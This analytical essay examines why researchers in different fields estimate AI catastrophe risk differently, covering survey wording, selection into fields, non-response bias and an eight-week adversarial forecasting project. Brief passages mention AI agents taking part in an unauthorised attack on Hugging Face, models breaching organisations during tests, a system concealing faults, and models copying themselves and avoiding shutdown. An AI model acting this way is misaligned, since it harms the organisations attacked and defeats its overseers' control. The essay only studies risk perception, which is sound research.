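These four people might agree on how likely each story is to end in permanent disempowerment. Suppose they all give the engineer's story 1%, the security specialist's 2%, the theorist's 6% and the governance researcher's 3%, and that no two of the stories can both happen. Each person should then answer 12%. But if each counts only the story that came to mind first, the theorist will answer 6% and the engineer 1%. The survey results would then show a sixfold gap between two people with identical beliefs. The gap would disappear if respondents read all four stories and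 gave a probability for each.

Specialists seem to think of dangers close to their own work. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article, describes what several experts fear from AI. Heidy Khlaaf, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, warns about AI in nuclear operations, and the biologist Steph Guerra warns about dangerous pathogens. Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project worries about the effects of automation on workers. But Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, chose the concentration of power, which isn't really a technical problem. Journalists also often ask people about their specialities, so the article can't show which dangers these experts would have thought of unprompted.

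No study seems to have tested whether fields react differently to the wording of an extinction question. In the closest surveys, Bo and colleagues compared fields but described each of their four harms in only one way, and AI Impacts randomised the wording but recruited authors from leading AI venues, where philosophers and governance researchers are probably rare. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American that the 2023 AI Impacts survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. In its defence of the survey, AI Impacts describes only comparisons between industry and academia and between regions of undergraduate study, and all of those groups had medians of at least 5%.

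O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers with different expectations answered the same question differently. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their top worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it was not. Hype was the top worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Differences by employer were smaller, with 7% of researchers in firms worried about hype, compared with 4% elsewhere. Since everyone answered the same open question, we can't tell from these results whether another wording would have changed the gaps.

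Researchers can also disagree widely when they all read the same definition. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a questionnaire that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet sent to Nordic researchers and experts, 50 of whom took part. It asked about extinction, or a comparable loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60–80%, while some respondents called it low and others said too little is known to estimate it. The three work at the same university, so they may have influenced one another, and their answers are weak evidence about mathematicians in general.

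A follow-up question could show how people interpret the vague wording. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey that included one, but the respondents were 241 AI models. Each model answered AI Impacts' question with a probability, then chose the most likely primary cause from four categories, including loss of control. Language models don't belong to academic fields, so their answers can't show how the fields differ. The same two questions would work just as well with engineers, philosophers and security specialists.

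A reliable test of whether wording affects fields differently would need more people than most surveys comparing fields have had. In 2023, wording changed the share of respondents who gave estimates of around 10% or more by up to ten percentage points. If that whole effect came from one field that made up half the sample, the share would have changed by 20 points in that field and not at all among everyone else. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a survey would need about 800 people, with about 200 from each of the two fields for each of two wordings. If the fields' reactions differed by only ten points, it would need more than 3,000.

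## How entry into a field and survey response can create a gap

Even a perfectly worded survey question will show a gap between two fields if people who are worried about AI are more likely to enter one of them. Suppose 1,000 graduates are choosing careers, and 200 of them put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 30% while the other 800 put it at 2%. Suppose also that 10% of the worried graduates and 0.5% of the others enter AI safety, and that nobody changes their mind.

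| | Put catastrophe at 30% | Put catastrophe at 2% | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All graduates | 200 | 800 | 7.6% |
| Those who enter AI safety | 20 | 4 | 25.3% |
| Those who do something else | 180 | 796 | 7.2% |

A survey of these people would find safety researchers more than three times as worried as everyone else, even though nobody has learned anything. The average level of worry outside the field hardly changes, because only 24 people have left to join it.

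The size of the gap depends on how much more the field appeals to worried people. In the table, a worried graduate is 20 times as likely as an unworried one to go into AI safety. If the field attracted 3% of the worried graduates and 1% of the others, it would have six worried members and eight unworried ones. Their average estimate would be 14%, compared with about 7.5% elsewhere.

Selection can also lower the average level of worry in a field, since people who expect a catastrophe may not want to help build AI. If an AI company attracted 1% of the worried graduates and 10% of the others, its 82 recruits would have an average estimate of less than 3%. Real selection is less neat, because some worried people join AI companies to work on safety, as Duvenaud did at Anthropic.

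The first example would also produce a correlation between knowledge and worry. Anyone who joins AI safety soon learns what instrumental convergence means. If nobody else learns it, people who know the term will average 25% and people who don't will average 7%, even though learning it made nobody more worried. Field's correlation could have arisen this way, particularly if it came mostly from his seven or so safety researchers.

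### Who answers a survey

A survey can also misrepresent a field if worried people are more likely to reply. Suppose that 30% of 10,000 researchers are concerned about an AI catastrophe. If 15% of the concerned researchers and 8% of the others answer a survey, it will get 450 replies from the first group and 560 from the second. About 45% of respondents will be concerned, compared with 30% of all the researchers.

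The calculation is simplest with odds, the number of concerned people divided by the number of others:

*odds among respondents = odds in the population × (response rate of concerned people ÷ response rate of the others)*

The odds of being concerned are 3,000 to 7,000 in the population, or about 0.43. Concerned people are 1.875 times as likely to reply, so the odds among respondents are about 0.80, which means about 45% of respondents are concerned. The result depends on the ratio of the two response rates, not on how high they are, so surveys with very different response rates can have the same bias.

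| Overall response rate | Concerned people who reply | Others who reply | Concerned share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6% | 3.2% | 45% |
| 10% | 15% | 8% | 45% |
| 15% | 22.5% | 12% | 45% |
| 40% | 60% | 32% | 45% |

A low response rate makes a large bias easier to produce, though it doesn't prove that a survey is biased. If 30% of a population is concerned and the overall response rate is 4%, a difference of less than three percentage points between the response rates of concerned people and everyone else is enough to raise the concerned share of the sample to 45%. At an overall rate of 40%, the same shift takes a difference of more than 28 points. At 90%, concerned people would make up only a third of the sample even if all of them responded.

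Non-response can create an apparent gap between two fields with the same views only if it affects them differently. Suppose 30% of both engineers and philosophers are concerned. If concerned engineers are 1.875 times as likely to reply as other engineers, while philosophers reply regardless of their views, the survey will show about 45% of engineers and 30% of philosophers as concerned. If concern raises the reply rate by the same factor in both fields, the survey will exaggerate concern in both but show no gap.

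Response bias can exaggerate a real difference between fields even when it is equally strong in both. If 30% of one field and 10% of another are concerned, and concerned people in both are 1.875 times as likely to reply as their colleagues, the survey will show about 45% and 17%, turning a 20-point difference into one of 27 points. Response rates in Müller and Bostrom's four groups ranged from 10% to 65%, so non-response could easily have affected some groups more than others.

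### Response rates in the two large surveys

AI Impacts puts the response rate at 15% for its own 2023 survey and 4% for the University College London survey, in which far fewer researchers seemed preoccupied with extinction. The London team analysed 4,260 responses from summer 2024, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). At a 4% response rate, the team would have sent more than 100,000 invitations.

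Both response rates come from a page on which AI Impacts defends its own methods and criticizes the rival London survey. AI Impacts says that the London survey apparently excluded 20% of completed responses and doesn't appear to report any attempt to measure or reduce non-response bias. These criticisms are relevant if correct, but AI Impacts chose the points of comparison. It acknowledges that the London survey was 53% larger. A larger sample makes the results more precise, but it doesn't correct for differences between the people who responded and those who didn't.

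AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they replied. It wrote individually to each researcher, offered payment and sent many reminders. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, so few can have quit at the questions about extinction.

AI Impacts says only around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Those people could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Many more people never opened the survey, and their reasons are harder to discover.

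In its next survey, AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they didn't want to take part. Only 12 of tens of thousands did. Two said they declined partly because they expected such research to lead to advocacy for slowing AI progress and to attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems, which they wanted to prevent. AI Impacts says the replies could suggest that about 10% of non-respondents don't take part because of their opinions, though it doubts the true figure is that high.

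The 2023 median would have changed little even if 10% of the people who didn't reply had stayed away because of their opinions. Suppose that all of them were sceptics who would have given the lowest estimates, and that nobody else's decision depended on their opinions. Since 85% of those invited didn't reply, the missing sceptics would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. The true median would then be roughly the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which AI Impacts reports was still 5%.

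The weak point in this calculation is the assumption about everyone else. Someone who says they have no time might have found 15 minutes for a subject they considered important, as AI Impacts itself points out. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also had a median of 5%, but that group could be missing sceptics too.

Recipients may also have recognised the organisers, who have links to the AI safety community. In 2022 Katja Grace tried several combinations of logos on the invitations, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and all got initial response rates of 8–9%. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation. Equal response rates also don't rule out bias, since a safety organisation's logo could attract some worried researchers and put off the same number of sceptics.

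Differences between demographic groups seem to have mattered less. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited. If their average estimate of catastrophe had been five points below men's, weighting their answers by their share of invitations would lower the overall average by less than a fifth of a point. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, at 84% of the overall rate, and their median estimates were higher. Their lower response rate would therefore make researchers look less worried than they are.

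AI Impacts has good evidence that non-response didn't create its 5% median, although it can't rule out a smaller distortion. The London survey's 4% response rate leaves more room for bias, but we can't tell from the rate alone in which direction. Researchers who worry about AI might be eager to share their views with a university team, or they might be tired of surveys.

Comparisons between fields are much more sensitive to who responds than the results of either of these surveys. If one more safety researcher had answered Field's questions and strongly agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, the group's average on that item would have risen from 1.57 to 2.0.

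### Experts who choose which risks to rate

Selection can also happen inside a survey, if respondents decide which questions to answer. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated the severity of a risk only if they claimed expertise in it. But every expert could choose up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns for the next five years.

The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Between rounds, the experts saw everyone's ratings and anonymous reasons. This is meant to clear up misunderstandings and let people learn from one another without deferring to the most famous participant.

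Experts ranked overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and unsafe use in medical emergencies, 8th among their top concerns but only 20th in severity. The study's design can't show whether this gap arose because outsiders worry about overreliance while those who study it know it isn't so bad.

Of the 272 experts who could name overreliance as a top concern, 111 claimed expertise in it (insiders) and 161 did not (outsiders). Suppose that 49 of the 272 named it, an invented number. They might include 20 insiders and 29 outsiders, which would be 18% of each group. Or they might include 40 insiders and 9 outsiders, which would make insiders more than six times as likely to name it. Overreliance would have the same overall ranking in both cases.

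The two questions also measure different things. The severity question used a detailed scale covering ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and damage to democracy. Loneliness and weaker social ties don't fit easily into any of them, so an expert could give overreliance a low severity rating and still name it as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have weighed concerns the scale didn't fully capture, or that risks outside a person's expertise may stand out more.

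A third problem is that a different set of experts judged each risk. Only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for lack of transparency. If experts on one risk are generally more pessimistic than experts on another, the severity ranking will partly reflect their pessimism rather than the severity of the risks.

Someone who thinks the idea of AI systems pursuing their own goals is confused may be less likely to claim expertise in it, which could skew estimates of loss-of-control risk. The 125 people who did claim expertise gave this risk about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody takes additional precautions. If the other 147 experts had also rated it and said 5%, the panel's average would have been between 10% and 11%. Some sceptics did rate the risk, though, including one who wrote that AI tools were not yet advanced enough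 to create their own goals.

Claiming expertise in a risk also didn't make someone a specialist in the usual sense, since the average panelist claimed it in more than eight of the 24. To join the panel, people needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as AI governance, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. So even panelists who didn't claim expertise in a particular risk had a background in the general subject.

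Recruitment may have made the panel even more worried. Saeri and colleagues sent 826 trackable invitations, and 163 recipients (20%) completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form, so there is no response rate for them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than their peers.

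Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, but the demographic information they report covers region, gender, type of organisation and claimed expertise, not academic discipline. These categories would not distinguish a philosopher from an engineer if both worked at a university and claimed expertise in governance failure. Employer is also a poor substitute for discipline, since only nine panel members worked at frontier AI companies.

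Comparing insiders with outsiders is more realistic. Everyone could choose top concerns, so an analyst could compare the 111 overreliance experts with the other 161, provided the public files link each person's choices to their expertise. Answers given before the experts read one another's reasons would be best, because the later rounds could have reduced any differences between them.

### How people join AI safety

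People often join a community before they take a job in its field. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical route in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. A computer science student who cares about the ethics of technology joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The student finds online forums about AI and the future of humanity, decides to work on reducing the risks, and takes a job building language models at a technology company.

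Ahmed and colleagues call AI safety an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examine how online community-building (including career advice), forecasting, research and prize competitions sustain it. A fund associated with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX also helped by paying for many projects in the area in 2022, but it closed when FTX collapsed.

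In the student's story, selection is hard to separate from knowledge. Members of the group learn the arguments, but those who find them silly can stop coming to meetings. After a year, the remaining members will be better informed and more worried than other students. Some will have changed their minds because of what they read, and others will have joined because they were already worried.

Grants and career advice can have a similar effect later. A young researcher who wants to work on loss of control may find a mentor and a salary within the community, while one who has come to doubt the scenario may have to look elsewhere for both, and so no longer be counted in surveys of the field.

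Ahmed and colleagues present the student as a hypothetical case that resembles real careers, but they don't estimate how many people follow this route. They also chose not to study other communities in depth. Economics and computer security have their own student societies, mentors and online forums, so it isn't clear that AI safety is unusual in how it recruits people. Shared values also don't show that a community is wrong about the facts.

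Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths. However, *What holds AI safety together*, a post by social science students who mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, found that universities were the most central institutions. It also found that frontier AI companies were surprisingly insular and that a small group of researchers with several affiliations connected the rest. These results are early, since the students were asking readers to check their dataset.

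### Separate circles of co-authors

Researchers who study AI safety and those who study AI ethics mostly write papers with people from their own field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using lists of keywords to sort them. Broadly, safety papers covered topics such as robustness and control, and ethics papers topics such as fairness and accountability.

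Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one of the two communities. This is a strong tendency, but the figure should be compared with about 50%, the share expected if people chose co-authors at random from two communities of roughly equal size.

The figure may also leave out many of the people who work on both sides. Just over half (51%) of the authors with at least two papers had published work that matched both sets of keywords. But the published percentages for safety (73.5%), ethics (68.2%) and both together (83.1%) are exactly consistent with there being only two groups. This suggests that Roytburg and Miller either excluded the mixed authors from the calculation or assigned each one to a single side.

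Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the communities as fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors appear in 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. So only about five percentage points come from the division between safety and ethics, and the rest comes from how scientists collaborate in general.

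The share of researcher pairs connected by a short chain is a better sign of separation. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of the pairs with one researcher from each side, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

Co-authorship and keywords don't measure beliefs. Two people may never write a paper together because one studies hiring software and the other studies deception in language models, even if they agree about the danger of both. Sorting by keyword also puts an engineer who makes image classifiers more robust into the safety community, whatever that engineer thinks about extinction. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the communities are more social and institutional than intellectual, but co-authorship data can't show which kind of barrier matters more. Working in separate circles could still help preserve a difference in beliefs, because people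 hear fewer objections from the other side.

Bo and colleagues recruited most of the respondents for their comparison of fields at the conference where Roytburg and Miller presented their paper. That conference aims to bring the two communities together, so it probably attracts the people in each who are most interested in the other. Recruiting there could therefore hide a gap between the communities.

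Suppose that a conference on the dangers of AI attracts only those of the 1,000 graduates who put the chance of catastrophe at 30%. Some of them work in AI safety and some don't, but both groups average 30%. A survey at the conference would find no gap, even though among all the graduates, the averages for those in and outside AI safety differ by 18 points.

### If good arguments attract people

A safety researcher could accept all this and reply that people enter the field because its arguments are good. Suppose all 1,000 graduates start with an estimate of 2%. They all read the case for taking AI risk seriously, and it convinces 200 of them, who raise their estimate to 30%. If the graduates then choose careers at the same rates as before, those in the field will again average 25% and everyone else 7%. The survey results would be identical, but this time an argument caused the worry, and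 the worry caused the choice of career.

Selection into a field does not by itself discredit the field's views. Many people become cancer researchers because they already believe cancer is a serious disease, and that is no reason to doubt them. Where a belief came from is a separate question from whether the evidence supports it. The same applies to sceptics of AI risk. An engineer may have chosen to build AI because she found a mistake in the arguments for danger.

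But the reply doesn't show that the arguments are good, because a persuasive bad argument would attract people in the same way. Surveys of the field can also miss people who weren't persuaded. Suppose 100 people spend a year studying an argument for a loss-of-control catastrophe. Forty decide it is sound and stay in AI safety, while sixty decide it fails and find other work. A later survey of the field would find that everyone who had studied the argument in depth accepted it, even though most of the original 100 rejected it.

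Agreement among specialists is stronger evidence when doubters can stay in the field. Some do stay in AI safety, such as the philosophers who criticised instrumental convergence while working with safety organisations. It is harder to find out how many people left because they stopped believing the risk was serious, since a survey that recruits current members of the field won't reach them.

### Philosophers of religion and nuclear scientists

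The gap between specialists and their colleagues is much larger in philosophy of religion. In a 2009 survey of academic philosophers, about 15% of all respondents accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with over 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion (Bourget and Chalmers, *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, 2014).

Philosophers of religion presumably know the arguments about God's existence better than other philosophers do. If that knowledge explained why more of them are theists, other philosophers would have good reason to move towards theism. Most don't draw that conclusion, because a religious student is more likely to want to spend a career on the subject, and an atheist who thinks the question is settled may prefer to work on something else.

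A person who thinks loss of control is absurd has little reason to spend years studying it, so sceptics will be rare among specialists whether or not the specialists are right. Similarly, an atheist may have little interest in the finer points of an argument for God. Someone who dismisses worried AI safety researchers on these grounds should apply the same reasoning to other fields. The comparison with religion is imperfect because many people grow up with religious beliefs, which is rarely true of beliefs about instrumental convergence.

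Disagreement about nuclear waste is closer to disagreement about AI, because both concern the danger of a technology. Barke and Jenkins-Smith surveyed about 1,000 scientists and engineers for *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993). Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did.

Each of the three explanations could account for this. Physicists may know more about reactors, and life scientists more about what radiation does to the body. Members of the two fields may require different kinds of evidence before they call something safe. Or students who disliked nuclear technology may have been more likely to choose biology.

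Barke and Jenkins-Smith also found differences by employer that scientists' fields didn't explain. Scientists at universities and in state or local government tended to see greater nuclear risks than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories, or as business consultants. Employers may have influenced their scientists' views, or scientists may have chosen employers they agreed with. A survey that questions people only once, after they have chosen a field and a job, can't show whether their views came before or after those choices.

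## How to tell knowledge, framing and selection apart

A survey that questions people once can measure the gap between two fields, but it can't divide that gap among the three explanations. Take alignment theorists whose average estimate of an AI catastrophe is 25%, and machine-learning engineers whose average is 7%. (These figures are invented.) Dividing the 18-point gap requires two more averages:

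- What the theorists would say if they knew only the arguments and findings that engineers know, say 20%.
- What they would say if they also read the question as engineers do and wanted the same kind of evidence, say 14%.

The gap is then a sum of three differences:

*(25 − 20) + (20 − 14) + (14 − 7) = 5 + 6 + 7 = 18 points*

Knowledge accounts for five points and framing for six. The other seven remain even when the theorists know what engineers know and judge it as engineers would, so those points count as selection.

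Nobody can observe the 20% or the 14% directly. A theorist can't unlearn instrumental convergence, and could only guess what they would think without knowing about it. Researchers have to estimate these values from other people, such as engineers who take a course on alignment.

The sizes of the parts also depend on the order of the steps. Someone who insists on observed cases gets little from an abstract argument, so losing the argument hardly changes their estimate. The same two fields could produce any of these results:

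| Order of the steps | Knowledge | Framing | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorists lose their arguments, then adopt the engineers' framing | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Theorists adopt the engineers' framing, then lose their arguments | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Engineers learn the theorists' arguments, then adopt their framing | 1 | 7 | 10 |

All three rows add up to 18, and none is wrong. The last row is the relevant one for judging whether a course for engineers would narrow the gap, and there teaching closes only one point. Averaging the rows would hide that small effect.

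The estimate for selection also includes whatever the other estimates miss. If the course conveys only half of what theorists know, the effect of the other half is counted as selection, as are any effects of employers' incentives.

### Teaching, wording and following students

If the knowledge explanation is right, engineers who learn the alignment literature will move towards the theorists' estimate, even if they had no wish to learn it. Researchers could test this by paying engineers to take a course and randomly assigning them to study either alignment or an unrelated subject for the same number of hours. Neither Gates's follow-up nor the Harvard study had such a control group. The alignment course should include the best objections to the case for danger, because otherwise it would test persuasion rather than knowledge. A second course could teach theorists what engineers know, since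 either group may lack relevant knowledge.

A few hundred people could be enough for such an experiment. If estimates typically vary by 20 points around the average, about 250 people on each course would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. Asking everyone for an estimate before the course would reduce this to about 90 per course, if their earlier and later answers correlate at about .8.

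Under the framing explanation, fields may read a vague question differently or have different standards of evidence, and each possibility needs its own experiment. If fields read a vague question differently, a precise version should narrow the gap between them. A survey can test this by randomly assigning the two versions within each field. To test for different standards of evidence, researchers can randomly assign the evidence instead. Everyone could read about the data-centre system that conceals faults, with half getting an abstract argument that this would happen and half getting a report of a test in which a real system did something similar. Both fields might find the report more convincing, but if the framing explanation is right, the difference should be larger among engineers.

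If selection explains the gap, the gap should exist before students train in their fields. To test this, researchers would have to ask students for their estimates before they choose a field, then follow them into their careers. If future theorists already average 17% and future engineers 10%, seven points of the later 18-point gap existed before training. This would still leave some doubt, because a student who read *Superintelligence* at 16 may have learned the arguments and begun to worry at the same time.

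Following students is slow, and so few enter AI safety that a cohort of 1,000 might produce only a couple of dozen theorists. A more practical start would be an AI safety course that has more applicants than places and admits people by lottery. Surveying the rejected applicants would show how worried people already are when they want to join the field. Comparing them with the admitted applicants would show what the course adds. The organisers would also have to keep surveying people who later leave the field.

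### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested the knowledge explanation over a much longer period than a five-minute text or an evening's talk allows. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely after the Institute's earlier forecasting tournament, and some critics suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI.

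For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in a relevant subject, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the earlier tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to give an existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

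The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for concern and could question outside specialists in three seminars. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

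"Existential catastrophe" had a strict definition. Either humanity goes extinct, or its population or economy collapses to a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years. The estimates for such an event by 2100 changed as follows:

| | Median before | Median after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

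The averages ended up about 4.5 points closer, entirely because the concerned group's average fell. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six cited the political response to AI, which they would probably have noticed without the project because GPT-4 had just come out and regulators and the public had begun to react. Only one clearly cited a point about the argument itself, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose.

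### How much the best question would settle

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's estimates for 2100. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of the resulting questions and spent about an hour each on four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would think catastrophe was if the event happened.

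The question that most reduced the disagreement between the two sides was about METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptical participant, given the alias Blake, and a concerned one, given the alias Yael.

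| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR reports these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Catastrophe estimate now | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| Estimate if METR reports them | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Estimate if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are now 22.7 points apart. A positive finding, meaning that the dangerous abilities appeared, would widen the gap to about 30.3 points, and a negative one would narrow it to about 19.2. The researchers combined the two forecasts into a 22% chance of a positive finding, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. Even the best available question is therefore expected to reduce this pair's disagreement by only about 5% (5.35% on the researchers' own logarithmic measure).

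How much the two groups would converge depends on the scale used to measure the gap. If METR did report these abilities, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25%. The gap would shrink by less than one percentage point, but the ratio would fall from 250 to one to 25 to one, and a tenfold increase is a serious change of mind for the sceptic.

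Small expected changes are also unavoidable for someone who starts at 0.1%. They can't expect more than a 10% chance of later believing the risk is 1% without contradicting their current estimate, because that possibility alone would put it above 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about the cruxes one at a time, so the results don't show how much several surprises together would change someone's estimate. And 2030 is early in a period that runs to 2100.

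### What lasting disagreement implies

There is strong evidence that these particular sceptics didn't doubt the case because they were unaware of the arguments. If that had been the reason, 80 hours with the arguments should have made a difference. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately, and sceptics mentioned instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on AI developers to be incautious.

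It is much weaker evidence about a typical engineer. The organisers chose participants by opinion, so the gap between the groups is not a gap between fields. They also chose sceptics whose estimates had stayed below 1% throughout a tournament in which participants were supposed to persuade one another. Anyone the arguments easily persuaded would no longer have qualified. The newcomers at the Harvard event had not been filtered this way, and many of them raised their estimates after an hour. Kestin and Soares found that people who had heard only a little about the arguments also gained the most confidence in their answers, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Arguments may well persuade people who haven't heard them but have little effect on those who have already rejected them.

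Adversarial collaborations in other fields rarely end with one side adopting the other's view either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had completed such projects. About a third said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, a quarter said that neither had, and the rest called it complicated. The sample excluded scholars who gave up halfway, so the true rate of belief change is probably lower.

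Rosenberg and colleagues think the two groups in the AI project differed in what they accept as evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics tended to think such arguments rarely hold up in a complicated world, and wanted demonstrations of dangerous abilities. If researchers found a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it accepted, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not change.

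One concerned participant pointed out that the groups also started from different defaults. Sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities. Concerned participants listed the things that would have to go right for it to survive. With four steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 6% chance of extinction and the second a 94% chance. Each calculation is correct if its list is correct, so more facts about AI won't resolve the dispute until people agree on which list describes the situation.

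This favours the framing explanation, but the project can't show where the different standards came from. Professional training might teach forecasters to distrust long arguments, or people who already distrust them might become forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know, and mention personality and social incentives as other possibilities.

Trust also makes knowledge, framing and selection harder to tell apart. Each group's most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would have become much less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates. The median sceptic would have ignored this but cared about the opinions of superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants expected only good evidence to persuade their peers, and so weren't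 simply deferring to them. A teaching experiment should vary who does the teaching, because engineers might learn more from another engineer than from an alignment theorist giving the same lectures.

### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered a wider range of harms over a longer period. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about the chance of AI causing human extinction, a halving of the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10 within the next thousand years. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

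| When the first bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

(These are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Both groups gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median year in which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Sceptics thought that many important tasks would still need people and that machines would take much longer to become capable in the physical world.

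A survey that asked only about 2100 would have made the sceptics look almost indifferent to AI, and several of them objected to being seen that way. One said that sceptics regard a 1% risk as high. The near-agreement could mislead too, because the broader question combines very different scenarios. These are the medians for three of them by 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
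| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Human misuse of AI causes a large fall in well-being | 2% | 4% |

The groups differed by a factor of 600 on the first outcome, a loss-of-control scenario, but by a factor of about 17 on extinction through misuse. The sceptics were more worried than the other group about the fall in well-being. Later work at the Institute seems to fit this pattern. Its chief executive writes on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* that superforecasters and subject experts have so far been relatively aligned on AI risks in biology and cybersecurity. Sceptics who want precedents can find them for misuse, since people have attacked one another with pathogens and computer viruses. An AI system deciding to wipe out humanity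 has no precedent, so a person's standard of evidence matters most in judging that scenario.

### The incidents of summer 2026 as a test

METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 AI agents under test at OpenAI had taken part in an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Any researchers who doubted loss-of-control scenarios mainly because nobody had observed anything similar should have revised their views most.

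The other explanations predict different patterns. If knowledge matters most, how much people revise their views should depend on how closely they followed the reports, whatever their field. If the gap comes entirely from selection, equally well-informed members of both fields should revise their views by the same amount.

"To the same extent" must refer to odds, not percentage points. Evidence that doubles everyone's odds of a catastrophe would take the theorists from 25% to 40% and the engineers from 7% to 13%. The theorists' estimate would rise by more than twice as many points, even though both fields found the evidence equally persuasive. Under the framing explanation, the engineers' odds should rise by a larger factor than the theorists'. If the engineers' odds tripled, for example, their estimate would reach about 18%.

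Even that result could arise because theorists who had expected such incidents were less surprised by them and so revised less. In the 2023 project, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that METR would report the three dangerous abilities by 2030, compared with 1% for the median sceptic. A good test therefore needs to record people's earlier estimates of the chance of such incidents, as well as their earlier estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

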